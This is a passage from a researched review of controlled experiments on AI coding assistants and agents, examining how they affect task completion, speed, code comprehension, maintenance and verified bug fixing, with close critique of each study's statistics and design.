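If half of the developers would finish without Copilot, the odds of finishing are 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.3 gives a completion rate with Copilot of 3.3/4.3, or 77%. If 80% would finish without Copilot, the odds rise from 4 to about 13, and the completion rate rises to 93%.

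| Completion without Copilot | With chat, low end of the interval | With chat, main estimate | With chat, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| 80% | 85% | 93% | 97% |

The true gain could therefore be modest or very large. The table also shows the change for one developer on one task, and the change in an average over many tasks would usually be smaller. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% chance of being finished and the other half have an 80% chance, so the average is 50%. An odds ratio of 3.3 raises those chances to 45% and 93%. The new average is 69%, compared with 77% in the table.

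The statistical evidence for the chat effect is borderline. Four forms of use make six possible pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the p-value for chat against no Copilot was 0.039, and the interval for the odds ratio widens to roughly 1.04 to 10.4, which only just excludes 1.

The researchers also tested whether the form of use mattered by comparing the full model with one that left it out. This gave p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That doesn't contradict the pairwise result, because a test of several differences together can miss one that stands out. But a strict analyst would not have gone on to the pairwise test after this result, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe that test as exploratory.

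Chat alone had a significant effect on completion compared with no Copilot, but in-code suggestions alone and the two forms combined did not. The paper doesn't directly compare chat with in-code suggestions for completion, so these results don't show that chat works better. In-code suggestions also had fewer kinds of task on which they could have an effect, because they couldn't be used for the summaries or the brainstorming.

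### What happens when developers choose the form

The developers chose which form of help to use, so those who got stuck with one form may have gone on to try the other. An attempt that began with chat alone would then count as "both", and the attempts still counted as "chat only" would be the easier successes.

A chat tool that has no effect could still appear to improve completion if developers who struggle are more likely to try in-code suggestions as well. Suppose developers start with chat in 100 attempts and finish 70, as many as they would have finished without it. In 20 of the 30 unfinished attempts, they get frustrated and try in-code suggestions too. They also try them in 15 of the finished attempts. That leaves 55 successes and 10 failures among the chat-only attempts, a completion rate of 85%. Compared with the 70% rate without any tool, the odds ratio is 2.4.

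The published results don't show how much of this sorting took place. In the invented example, only 15 of the 35 people who used both forms finish, whereas the real study found no significant difference between using both and using neither. But the researchers suspect that people switched because their first choice wasn't working, and Brandebusemeyer says in the interview with the Hasso Plattner Institute that using both forms can be a sign that the first one suited the problem badly. If so, it would be fairer to compare everyone who used Copilot in any form with everyone who didn't, and better still to compare the two groups as assigned.

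The "no Copilot" attempts may also be mixed. The researchers labelled attempts by what the recordings showed, so a developer who was allowed Copilot but ignored it would apparently be counted with those who weren't allowed it. People might ignore the tool because a task looked easy, which would make the no-Copilot group look better than it should. This would understate the chat result, while the sorting of failures would exaggerate it.

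*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem. It randomly assigned 243 programmers, mostly students, to work without AI, with in-code suggestions or with chat, and nobody could switch. The programmers had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could, and a task counted only if the code passed hidden tests. Programmers with better models were more productive, particularly in how fast they completed tasks.

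Mozannar and colleagues recruited 263 people but dropped the 20 who finished no tasks or wrote no code for 15 minutes, which weakens their study as a measure of completion. If more of those 20 were working without AI than with it, removing them would make AI look less helpful than it was.

The same experiment suggests that preference is a poor guide to performance. Programmers who accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat more often tended to find the tool more helpful, but they didn't necessarily do better. Something similar may have happened at SAP. For 14 of the 20 developers with complete recordings, in-code suggestions made up more than half of their Copilot use. Respondents to Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' questionnaire also agreed more strongly that in-code suggestions made people productive (an average of 4.33) than that chat did (3.8). Yet chat was the only form of Copilot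 use significantly linked to finishing tasks.

### Which kinds of task people left unfinished

Task completion varied more clearly with the kind of task (p = 0.0012 after correction) than with the form of use. Developers finished coding and brainstorming tasks most often. The table gives the model's estimates for the other four kinds compared with coding. The last two columns show what these estimates imply if 95% of coding attempts without Copilot succeed, a figure chosen only for illustration.

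| Kind of task | Log-odds against coding | Corrected p-value | Implied completion, no Copilot | Implied completion, chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 | – | 95% | 98% |
| Documentation | −2.32 | 0.14 | 65% | 86% |
| Debugging | −2.92 | 0.029 | 51% | 77% |
| Summary | −2.96 | 0.030 | 50% | 76% |
| Unit testing | −3.25 | 0.009 | 42% | 71% |

These differences are large but very imprecise. For debugging, the uncorrected 95% interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.35 times the odds for coding. If the rate for coding were 95%, the rate for debugging could be anywhere from 14% to 87%. After correction, the gap between documentation and coding could be due to chance.

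The model assumes that chat adds the same 1.19 to the log-odds of every kind of task, so the last two columns can't show which kinds it helps most. Debugging and testing rise by more than 25 points and coding by only 3, but only because coding starts near 100% and has little room to improve. To find out where chat helped most, the researchers would have needed interaction terms, which let its effect vary by kind of task. They might have had too little data for that, with about 42 attempts at each kind and only about 10 of those by people who weren't allowed Copilot.

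So the model can't support the extended paper's suggestion that chat particularly helps with tasks that need higher-level reasoning or explanation. Nor can it support the paper's advice to use in-code suggestions for routine code, documentation and tests, and chat for debugging, brainstorming and summaries. That advice is reasonable enough and matches what participants said they preferred, but nobody has shown from these data that developers who follow it finish more tasks.

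The chat effect might come largely from work that wasn't programming. Chat was the only Copilot feature developers could use for the summaries, so everyone who used Copilot there counts as a chat-only user. Up to about 30 of the chat-only attempts could be summaries of an email or a meeting. Chat assistants are good at summarising emails, and a strong effect there could raise the average for chat even if chat did little for the code. The model adjusts for summaries being harder than coding, but that doesn't correct the average if chat was unusually useful for summaries.

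The brainstorming tasks cause a more technical problem because everyone completed them. The model's fit keeps improving slightly as the estimated advantage of brainstorming grows, so the best estimate is infinite, and the software stops at some large number with an enormous margin of error. Statisticians call this complete separation, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it made their models unstable. However, tasks that everyone finishes provide almost no information about the tools, so the perfect score on brainstorming shouldn't inflate the estimate for chat.

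Almost any list of ideas will do for a task like suggesting team-building activities, but a unit test or a bug fix has to meet a definite standard. Testing may have a lower completion rate partly because the people labelling the recordings could more easily see what was missing.

Finally, the study used only two tasks for each kind of work, so its comparison of debugging with coding compares two particular bugs with two particular coding problems. Matching the code for complexity doesn't make the tasks equally difficult, since a fault in a short function can be harder to find than one in a long function. A different pair of bugs might have given quite a different result, however many developers took part. The separate experiments on debugging, testing and documentation are therefore better evidence about those kinds of work.

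### The speed result compares people who don't exist

Copilot also appeared to make developers faster. Tasks took an estimated 36% less time with chat alone and 37% less with in-code suggestions alone than without Copilot, and both differences were statistically significant. With both forms, tasks took an estimated 20% less time, but that difference was not significant.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the model for time also includes the number of chat prompts and in-code suggestions. The estimate for chat therefore compares a developer who used chat with one who sent the same number of prompts without using Copilot, and no such developer exists. In effect, the 36% is the saving before counting the time associated with each prompt.

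If each additional prompt went with a 7% longer task, a developer who sent one prompt would save about 31% of the time, and one who sent six would save about 3%. The actual averages were broadly similar. Tasks done with chat took less time than the 343 seconds without Copilot when the developer sent up to six prompts, and mostly took longer beyond that. With in-code suggestions, tasks took less time up to 13 prompts.

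Brandebusemeyer and colleagues take this as a sign that moderate use helps and excessive use creates extra work. That may be true, but difficult tasks also take longer and lead to more prompts. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to assign prompt limits at random.

The model also adjusts for how demanding developers rated the task afterwards. This is questionable because Copilot might save time by making a task less demanding, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the real saving. Developers could also have rated a task as demanding because they had struggled with it for a long time.

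Comparing the two assigned groups avoids most of these difficulties, and the comparison found no significant difference in how long tasks took. If Copilot really cut task time by more than a third, Group B should have been noticeably faster in the first session. But with only 10 or 11 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The paper doesn't report the size of the difference or make clear whether the comparison covered only the first session or both. Over both sessions, half of Group A's tasks also had Copilot, which would halve the expected difference between the groups.

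The keyboard may also have favoured Copilot. The study laptop had a German layout, which the developers in California weren't used to. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues expect no bias from this because every task and every form of use involved typing. But developers who accept a suggestion with one key don't have to type its brackets and semicolons, which are common in Java and in different places on a German keyboard. The unfamiliar layout probably affected speed more than completion, although a frustrated developer might also give up sooner.

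### Workload in the sessions and in ordinary work

The developers rated the workload of each task on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Scores were about a third lower with chat alone than without Copilot, and about 45% lower with in-code suggestions alone. Using both made no significant difference.

The results were different for the developers' ordinary work. Between the sessions, they logged 445 tasks in a paper diary and used AI for about 27% of them. They recorded times and ratings but not whether they finished each task, so a completion rate can't be calculated. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that developers rated development tasks, such as coding, debugging and testing, as more mentally demanding with AI than without it (4.72 against 4.14 on a seven-point scale). They rated their productivity about the same, at 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without.

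People may have reported more mental demand with AI because they used it for harder tasks. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this less likely, because participants mostly described using AI for monotonous work. They suspect that checking and correcting the output took effort. The link between AI use and mental demand remained after they accounted for the kind and length of the task. Either way, the relief that developers felt on six-minute exercises didn't carry over to their ordinary work.

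The first paper reported higher productivity ratings with AI across all the diary tasks. But developers used AI for 55% of their development tasks and 8% of their other tasks, so that comparison was largely between different kinds of work. The extended version breaks the productivity ratings down by kind of work, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives development tasks an average rating of 4.57, although the averages with and without AI are both below 4. The productivity figures for the three kinds of work are also almost identical to those for mental demand, which suggests that the researchers analysed the same ratings twice by mistake.

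## Writing new code: multi-step assignments with chatbots and agents

The tasks in the SAP study took about six minutes each. In longer assignments with several steps, a developer can run out of time or finish with a mistake in an earlier step. People usually got further through these assignments with AI, but in one experiment most of those who reached the end had made a mistake along the way. Several research teams also took the tool away afterwards to see whether people could still work with the code it had helped them write.

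### Children learning Python with a code generator

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these experiments, followed 69 learners aged 10 to 17 through a three-week online Python course. None had written text-based code before. In each of the 45 exercises, learners wrote a short program and then modified it. For the writing, 33 learners could use a code generator built on Codex, the model behind early versions of Copilot, and 36 worked without it. The researchers paired learners with similar scores on a test of Scratch, a language in which children program by joining blocks, and randomly chose which of each pair got the generator.

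| During the course | With the generator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the exercises | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Average score for programs written | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Average time per program | 210 seconds | 361 seconds |
| Average score for modifications (no generator for anyone) | 66.2% | 58.4% |

Kazemitabaar and colleagues call the first row a completion rate, but it includes exercises that learners skipped. Learners could look at the solution and move on after 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the exercise's difficulty. The row therefore measures how far they got in seven sessions, and someone who skipped every exercise could reach 100%. The scores are better evidence that the generator helped. Graders took off 25% for each major fault, so the 36-point gap amounts to almost one and a half fewer major faults per program.

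The large gain is unsurprising because Codex could solve 41 of the 45 exercises from their unedited descriptions. About a third of the learners' requests were word-for-word copies of the description. They handed in the generator's code unchanged in half of the programs where they used it.

Neither group had the generator for the modifications, or for two tests held one day after the course and a week after that. The lead in writing programs disappeared without it. On the first test, learners who had trained with the generator averaged 61.3% and the others 62.9%. A week later, they averaged 59.1% and the others 49.8%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The generator greatly improved the work learners handed in while using it, but had no clear effect on what they could do without it.

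The course may have protected the learners who had the code generator, since everyone had to modify a program by hand after each exercise. A learner who only accepted generated code would get much less practice. The test scores also exclude any topic that a learner had not got halfway through. Only 9 of the 36 learners without the generator finished the last topic, compared with 23 of the 33 with it, so this rule probably removed more slower learners from the group without the generator and made that group look better.

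In the later test, learners who had trained without the generator skipped 33% of the tasks, and those who had trained with it skipped 14%. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report this difference as highly significant. However, their figures are consistent with a calculation that treats every task as a separate observation, even though each learner did several, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

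### Finished steps and correct steps

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave harder assignments to 76 people, mostly students on university software engineering courses. Three quarters had done an internship or worked in industry. Each participant had 25 minutes for one of two assignments, both designed so that a chatbot couldn't solve them from a few short prompts. The three-step Python assignment involved controlling GitHub from a program, for example to create ten repositories (online project folders). In the four-step Java assignment, participants set up a database, wrote code to read and change it, and used it to answer business questions.

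The researchers counted a step as completed if the participant had carried out the required actions, and as correct if the result worked.

| Step | Completed, AI | Completed, no AI | Correct, AI | Correct, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 1 | 31 of 31 | 8 of 8 | 15 of 31 | 1 of 8 |
| Python 2 | 27 of 31 | 4 of 8 | 21 of 31 | 1 of 8 |
| Python 3 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 8 | 16 of 31 | 0 of 8 |
| All Python steps | 22 of 31 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 31 | 0 of 8 |
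| Java 1 | 31 of 31 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 31 | 1 of 6 |
| Java 2 | 25 of 31 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| Java 3 | 13 of 31 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| Java 4 | 10 of 31 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| All Java steps | 10 of 31 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 31 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 62 people who used AI, 32 (52%) completed every step of their assignment, but only 10 (16%) got every step right. The completion rate therefore depends on whether it counts all finished assignments or only correct ones.

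Mistakes accumulate over several steps. Among 31 AI users, the success rates on the three Python steps were 48%, 68% and 52%, but only 8 people got all three right. If mistakes at different steps were unrelated, the number would have been about 5 (0.48 × 0.68 × 0.52 ≈ 17%). It was higher because people who got one step right were more likely to get the others right too. A tool that helps with each step can therefore still leave most people without a complete, working solution.

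Both groups completed some steps incorrectly, but AI users got further and a larger share of the steps they completed was correct. Across both assignments, AI users completed 159 steps and got 91 (57%) right, while people without AI completed 20 and got 3 (15%) right.

This doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Wu and colleagues put people who had never or rarely used AI for programming in the group without it, and everyone else in the group with it. Software engineering students who rarely used AI were unusual by the time of the study. They might have had less programming experience or less interest in new tools, and either could affect how they did on an unfamiliar assignment. The grouping suited the researchers' aim of watching people work in the way they were used to, but it can't support their conclusion that AI "markedly boosted both completion and correctness".

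The researchers also excluded four people who didn't complete the tasks during class. If they ran out of time, leaving them out raised the completion rate of whichever group they came from.

The time limit probably accounts for some of the zeros. People without AI felt more rushed and more frustrated than those with it, and given an afternoon, some of the 14 would surely have reached the last step. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach, and 45% described doing familiar work faster. Because of the 25-minute limit, the count of 22 out of 31 against 0 out of 8 could equally be an example of either.

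Participants watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they were doing in each stretch. AI users labelled about 10 percentage points more of the stretches as running code than the others did, and about 15 points fewer as reading and understanding. This may help explain why AI users got so far in the assignment but made so many mistakes, although people who rarely use AI may read more anyway.

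### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to two groups so that the groups would be alike at the start. Most had at least seven years of experience, and all used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a correct solution to either task on request.

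All 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. If the four failures were unrelated to the assistant, all four would still fall in the same group about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the assistant improved completion. The time saving was small. People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average, and those without it took about 25 (p = 0.39).

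The gap was bigger in an earlier pilot with 20 people, where 90% of those with the assistant finished both tasks in time, against 60% of those without it. The assistant also made people significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that several people without the assistant were struggling with ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text or catch an error, rather than with Trio. Shen and Tamkin weren't interested in syntax problems, so they added hints about syntax for the main study, and the gap in completion shrank from 30 percentage points to 15.

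The numbers are small, so chance could explain part of that change. But the change suggests that some of the assistant's effect on completion in the pilot came from helping people past small obstacles that a short list of reminders could also remove. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on what else the researchers let people look up.

The assistant saved so little time partly because people spent a long time writing requests. Some asked up to 15 questions, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions and waiting for answers. The four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 19.5 minutes, while another four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 31 minutes.

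Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is substantial, and it was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

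The quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who delegated everything averaged 39%. Participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more interested in learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin did not encourage learning, since they told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee. A developer who expects to use a library for the next two years has more reason to learn it.

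In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI despite being told not to, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Without such checks, control participants who secretly used AI would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Adding to a game without the agent

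*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone some form of AI. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web game with either an agent or a restricted chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, and the student could accept or reject its changes. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code. It answered syntax questions with generic examples a few lines long and was instructed to refuse to write or debug the game.

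The game, "zic-zac-zoe", is a variation on tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Students had 50 minutes. An AI model then marked each game against 15 rules that the students hadn't seen, such as whether the game detects a tie and whether players can overwrite an occupied square. Two researchers also marked 20 of the games, and the model's marks agreed almost perfectly with those of the one researcher it was compared with.

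Students with the agent met more of the rules and finished sooner. They also did well regardless of background, whereas students with the chatbot built better games if they knew more about web programming. The score is the share of rules met, not a completion rate, so a student can get 14 out of 15 for a game that doesn't detect when a player fills a column.

Students then answered twelve questions about their own code. Another model generated the questions for each submission, and students could not see the rest of their code while answering.

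| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this part do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so students with the agent could barely recognise their own code. But failing to recognise code isn't quite the same as failing to understand it, since people remember what they have typed and a developer can quickly look up a function's name. The question about what a piece of code does is a fairer test of understanding, and there the gap was 23 points. The groups scored the same, however, on the question closest to actual maintenance, about what would happen if the code changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, though a quarter of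 the answers were wrong.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game with only the restricted chatbot to help. They had to colour the symbols, add a reset button and add a way to win by taking all four corners. The agent group did about as well as the chatbot group. It scored an estimated 3.8 percentage points higher, or about half a rule out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval from two rules lower to nearly three higher.

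This seems odd at first, because the agent group started with better games, and a better starting game automatically raises the extension score. For instance, a game that can't detect a win fails the rule about winning with four corners, however good its author is. If the two groups had been equally able to extend their code, the agent group should have scored higher.

Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split the difference into parts. Converted into rules out of 12, their estimates are:

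| How the agent affected the extension | Share of rules met | Rules out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Through a better first version | +0.177 | +2.1 |
| Through weaker comprehension | −0.204 | −2.4 |
| In other ways | +0.065 | +0.8 |
| Total | +0.038 | +0.5 |

On this account, the agent group gained about two rules from starting with better code and lost slightly more than that from understanding it less well. The explanation is plausible, but the study randomized only who got the agent, not how well students understood their code. A talented or patient student will probably both answer more questions correctly and extend the game better, so the model may overstate the effect of comprehension. The model adjusts for students' scores on a web programming quiz, but that only partly corrects for this problem.

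Switching tools could also have held the agent group back. They had five minutes to get used to the chatbot before extending their game, while the others had already worked with it for up to 50 minutes. Most students also hadn't expected to extend their code, and someone who knows they will have to maintain a program might review the agent's changes more carefully.

Because no group worked entirely without AI, the experiment can't show whether either tool is better than working without one. It also can't show how the agent compares with an ordinary chatbot, which would have written much of the game if asked. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, come closer to that second comparison. They gave 24 developers work on an unfamiliar existing program, with Copilot as either an agent or a chat assistant. Average time was 61.7% lower with the agent, but the code was not significantly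 more correct. This experiment also had no group without AI.

### When another developer takes over

At work, developers often extend code that someone else wrote. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in an experiment that 151 people completed, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes. In the second, other developers added another feature to the resulting code, without AI. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before agents became common, and the AI tools used were mostly Copilot and ChatGPT.

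In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter for developers with AI. The researchers estimated a saving of 55.9% for habitual AI users, close to the figure Peng and colleagues found in 2022. But the researchers had assigned people to use AI only if they already liked working with it, so the comparison isn't randomized. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks, and for most of these the researchers used the developer's own estimate, to the nearest half hour, of how long the work had taken.

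Borg and colleagues also recorded how many of the people they assigned to each group handed in a solution that passed the acceptance tests, which check that a program does what the assignment asked:

| First phase | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 118 | 106 |
| Never started | 51 | 36 |
| Handed in a valid solution | 38 | 38 |
| Valid, as a share of those assigned | 32.2% | 35.8% |
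| Valid, as a share of those who started | 57% | 54% |

Developers with AI were thus faster but about equally likely to finish, as one would expect from a task without a time limit. The comparison is loose because participants were volunteers working at home for a signed book and a chance to talk to its author, and many who gave up had probably just lost interest. Still, the number of people who started but never submitted a valid solution provides no evidence that AI helped many finish who would otherwise have failed.

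For the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each new developer a solution from the first. The 40 who extended code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who extended code written without it took 173. The times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code.

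Using AI to write the original code doesn't seem to have affected whether developers finished extending it, either. The researchers invited about three developers per solution, which works out to roughly 117 invitations for AI-assisted code and 111 for the rest. By that estimate, about a third of each group completed the task.

The finished code also differed little in quality. Borg and colleagues scored it from 1 to 10 with CodeHealth, which takes off points for features that make code hard to follow. CodeScene, Borg's employer, sells the measure. Code first written with AI averaged 8.49, and code first written without it averaged 8.44. However, developers who extended AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated function worse (55% against 31%), while those who extended the other code more often introduced a fault in how functions pass data to each other.

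The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They also gave these developers only solutions that had passed the acceptance tests, so nobody had to repair broken AI code. Most of the additions were short, with a median of 123 lines from developers with AI and 166 from those without. In a rare exception, one developer with AI added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library.

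These results are compatible with those of Balepur and colleagues. In the second phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment, participants extended code they hadn't written, so all of it was unfamiliar to them. The students in the game experiment extended code that was nominally their own. Code written with AI may be no harder for someone else to take over, while the person who produced it loses some of an author's usual head start. When the same few people maintain a program for years, that loss could add a good deal of time that neither experiment would have measured.

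## Debugging: bug fixes checked by a proof tool

The second phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment did not test debugging, because developers received only working code. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers with and without AI and used a mathematical proof tool to check their fixes. The programmers with AI solved fewer tasks, but only 25 people took part and the AI was a weak model. Results from other debugging experiments are mixed.

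### How a fix can pass the tests and leave the fault in place

To debug a program, a developer reproduces the failure, locates the fault behind it, changes the code and confirms that the fault has gone. Even reproducing the failure can be hard. In *WitnessGym* (2026), the best of six coding agents demonstrated a bug by running code in 68.9% of cases.

The fault may be far from where the program fails. *Exploring Interaction Patterns for Debugging* (Chopra, Soares and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that crashed when it tried to read data from empty text. Copilot's chat assistant explained that the text was empty and suggested a way to handle that. The fault was in another part of the program, which wrote the data to a temporary store but did not return to the beginning before reading it. A check for empty text would stop the crash, but the data would still be missing. One participant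 complained that such fixes "cure the symptoms instead of the actual disease".

Huang and colleagues distinguish between valid and correct fixes. A valid fix runs and removes the failures that somebody observed. A correct fix removes the fault itself. In the easiest of their nine tasks, a function should return the absolute value of a number (its size without the sign) but returns negative numbers unchanged. Suppose the only test checks that −3 becomes 3. A programmer could add a line that returns 3 whenever the input is −3. This fix would be valid because the test would pass, but the function would still return −4 when given −4.

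More tests would catch this trick, but tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, while a proof tool covers all of them. Huang and colleagues used AutoProof, which works on programs written in the language Eiffel. Eiffel programs can include contracts, which state precisely what each part of the program requires and guarantees. For a deposit into a bank account, the contract might require a positive amount and guarantee that the balance rises by exactly that amount. AutoProof tries to prove mathematically that the code always meets its contract, without running the program.

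AutoProof checks code against its contract, so it can miss errors in the contract itself. One of the nine faults was in a contract that allowed a clock's hour to be set to 24. AutoProof could detect this because another part of the contract limited the hour to 23. If both parts had allowed 24, the proof would have succeeded even though the clock was wrong.

### Nine faulty programs in two hours

Huang and colleagues recruited volunteers with at least a basic knowledge of Eiffel from their own institute, a group of Eiffel users, LinkedIn and personal contacts. The invitation mentioned program verification but not AI. They randomly assigned 14 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, through a chat website, and 15 to a group that could not use AI. Nobody could use a search engine, but everyone could read AutoProof's tutorial. Participants had two hours for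 all nine tasks.

Four people never took part, all of them in the AI group, which left 10 people with AI and 15 without. If dropping out were unrelated to group, all four dropouts would come from the same group about 10% of the time. The imbalance may well be chance, as Huang and colleagues believe. But the AI group lost more than a quarter of its members, and if those four were unusually good or bad at debugging, their absence could have changed the result.

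Huang and colleagues compared the lowest, highest and median number of tasks solved, and the AI group did worse on all three. It also submitted more incorrect solutions. At least one person without AI solved the hardest task, but nobody with AI did. AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks and on the second hardest, but on tasks they failed to solve, people with AI often spent a long time following bad advice.

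Huang and colleagues did no significance tests because the groups were so small. They chose their questions and measures before the experiment, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave the most striking results. One of them, Bertrand Meyer, had published a 2023 article, "AI does not help programmers", but a proof tool leaves little room for a researcher's opinions to affect the scores.

Participants with less than five years of programming experience did clearly better with AI, while more experienced programmers did better without it, by a smaller margin. People who knew Eiffel well may also have benefited from AI, perhaps because they could spot bad suggestions quickly. These comparisons involve very few people, since dividing ten AI users into two groups leaves at least one group with five or fewer.

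Experience could also distort the overall result, because Huang and colleagues didn't balance the two groups by experience. Suppose novices solve three tasks without AI and five with it, while experienced programmers solve seven without it and six with it. If the AI group has five novices and five experienced programmers, it would average 5.5 tasks, up from 5 without AI. If the other group has three novices and twelve experienced programmers, it would average 6.2. AI would then appear to do harm even though it helped the group that used it.

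### The loop of failed suggestions

Huang and colleagues watched about 50 hours of screen recordings to find out what went wrong. They describe a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggests a fix, the programmer tries it, AutoProof can't verify it, and the programmer tries again based on the same mistaken idea.

The hardest task shows how this can happen. The program searches a sorted list for the first place where a target number appears. It checks the middle number, then repeats the search on the half that must contain the target. If the list is 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and the target is 3, the middle number is 8, so the search should continue to the left. The faulty program doesn't narrow the search properly when the target is smaller than the middle number. If the right-hand limit stays where it was, the middle number is 8 again, and the search never ends.

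A model might instead suggest changing the comparison between the two numbers from "less than" to "less than or equal to". That looks reasonable, because such mistakes are common in searches. AutoProof then can't prove part of the contract. The programmer gives this result to the model, which suggests another change to the comparison and leaves the real fault in place. A failed proof shows that something is still wrong, or at least unproved, but it doesn't necessarily show which line to change.

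In one recorded session on this task, the participant pasted in the faulty program, and the model listed several problems, some of them imaginary, with a possible fix for each. One of the fixes was correct, but the model didn't indicate which were more likely to work. The participant tried them one by one, got frustrated and gave up before reaching the correct one.

Such loops also leave less time for the other tasks, because all nine shared the same two hours, or about 13 minutes each. A programmer who spends 40 minutes in a loop has used up the time for three tasks. The AI group may therefore have left some tasks unsolved because they had too little time to attempt them properly.

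Most participants didn't simply accept what the model gave them. Half of the AI users never pasted its code, and pasted code ended up in a final solution only once. Experienced programmers sent an average of 4.9 requests, compared with 25 for the less experienced. The most successful users gave the model both the code and AutoProof's output, then decided which parts of the answer to use. Huang and colleagues sensibly recommend this approach, but the participants chose how to work, so the most successful may have been those who understood the faults better.

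### Security holes and hidden tests

A superficial fix is especially dangerous when the bug is a security hole, because an attacker can look for a way around the fix. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, expected AI to produce more superficial fixes. They designed an experiment to test this and tried it on eight PhD students.

The students repaired security holes in Python programs taken from open-source projects. They could run visible tests as often as they liked. Some checked that the program still did its job, and others ran one attack against it. When a student submitted a fix, the researchers ran hidden tests with different attacks on the same weakness, so a fix that blocked only the visible attack would fail. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that correct fixes passed the hidden tests and that the original programs failed them.

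Each student repaired two programs with GPT-4o mini and two without AI, with 20 minutes for each:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the functional tests | 8 (50%) | 9 (56%) |
| Passed all the security tests | 8 (50%) | 7 (44%) |
| Superficial fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |
| Average time | 13.8 min | 15.6 min |

Two fixes were superficial, meaning they passed the functional tests but failed a security test. Both came from students working without AI, the opposite of what Biolo and colleagues expected. But even if AI made no difference, two such fixes would fall in the same condition about half the time. The functional and security results each differ by a single attempt between conditions. The odds ratio for passing the security tests is 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.2, and even that interval treats the 32 attempts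 as coming from 32 different people. The pilot is therefore compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

If attempts that ran out of time count as 20 minutes, the completed ones took about 9 minutes with AI and 13.6 without. So AI users who finished were faster, but slightly more AI users didn't finish than people working without AI.

The students also said they knew little about the security problems involved and trusted the AI's output without checking it much. That didn't lead to any superficial fixes in the pilot, but it could when the model is wrong. One student broke the rules by using a different model installed on a computer, which makes the comparison less reliable.

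The researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers for the main study and give them 30 minutes per program. Participants using AI can choose GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. These are small models that people can use for free, so the study would provide little evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. Unlike a proof, the hidden tests cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of.

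### Other experiments with people debugging

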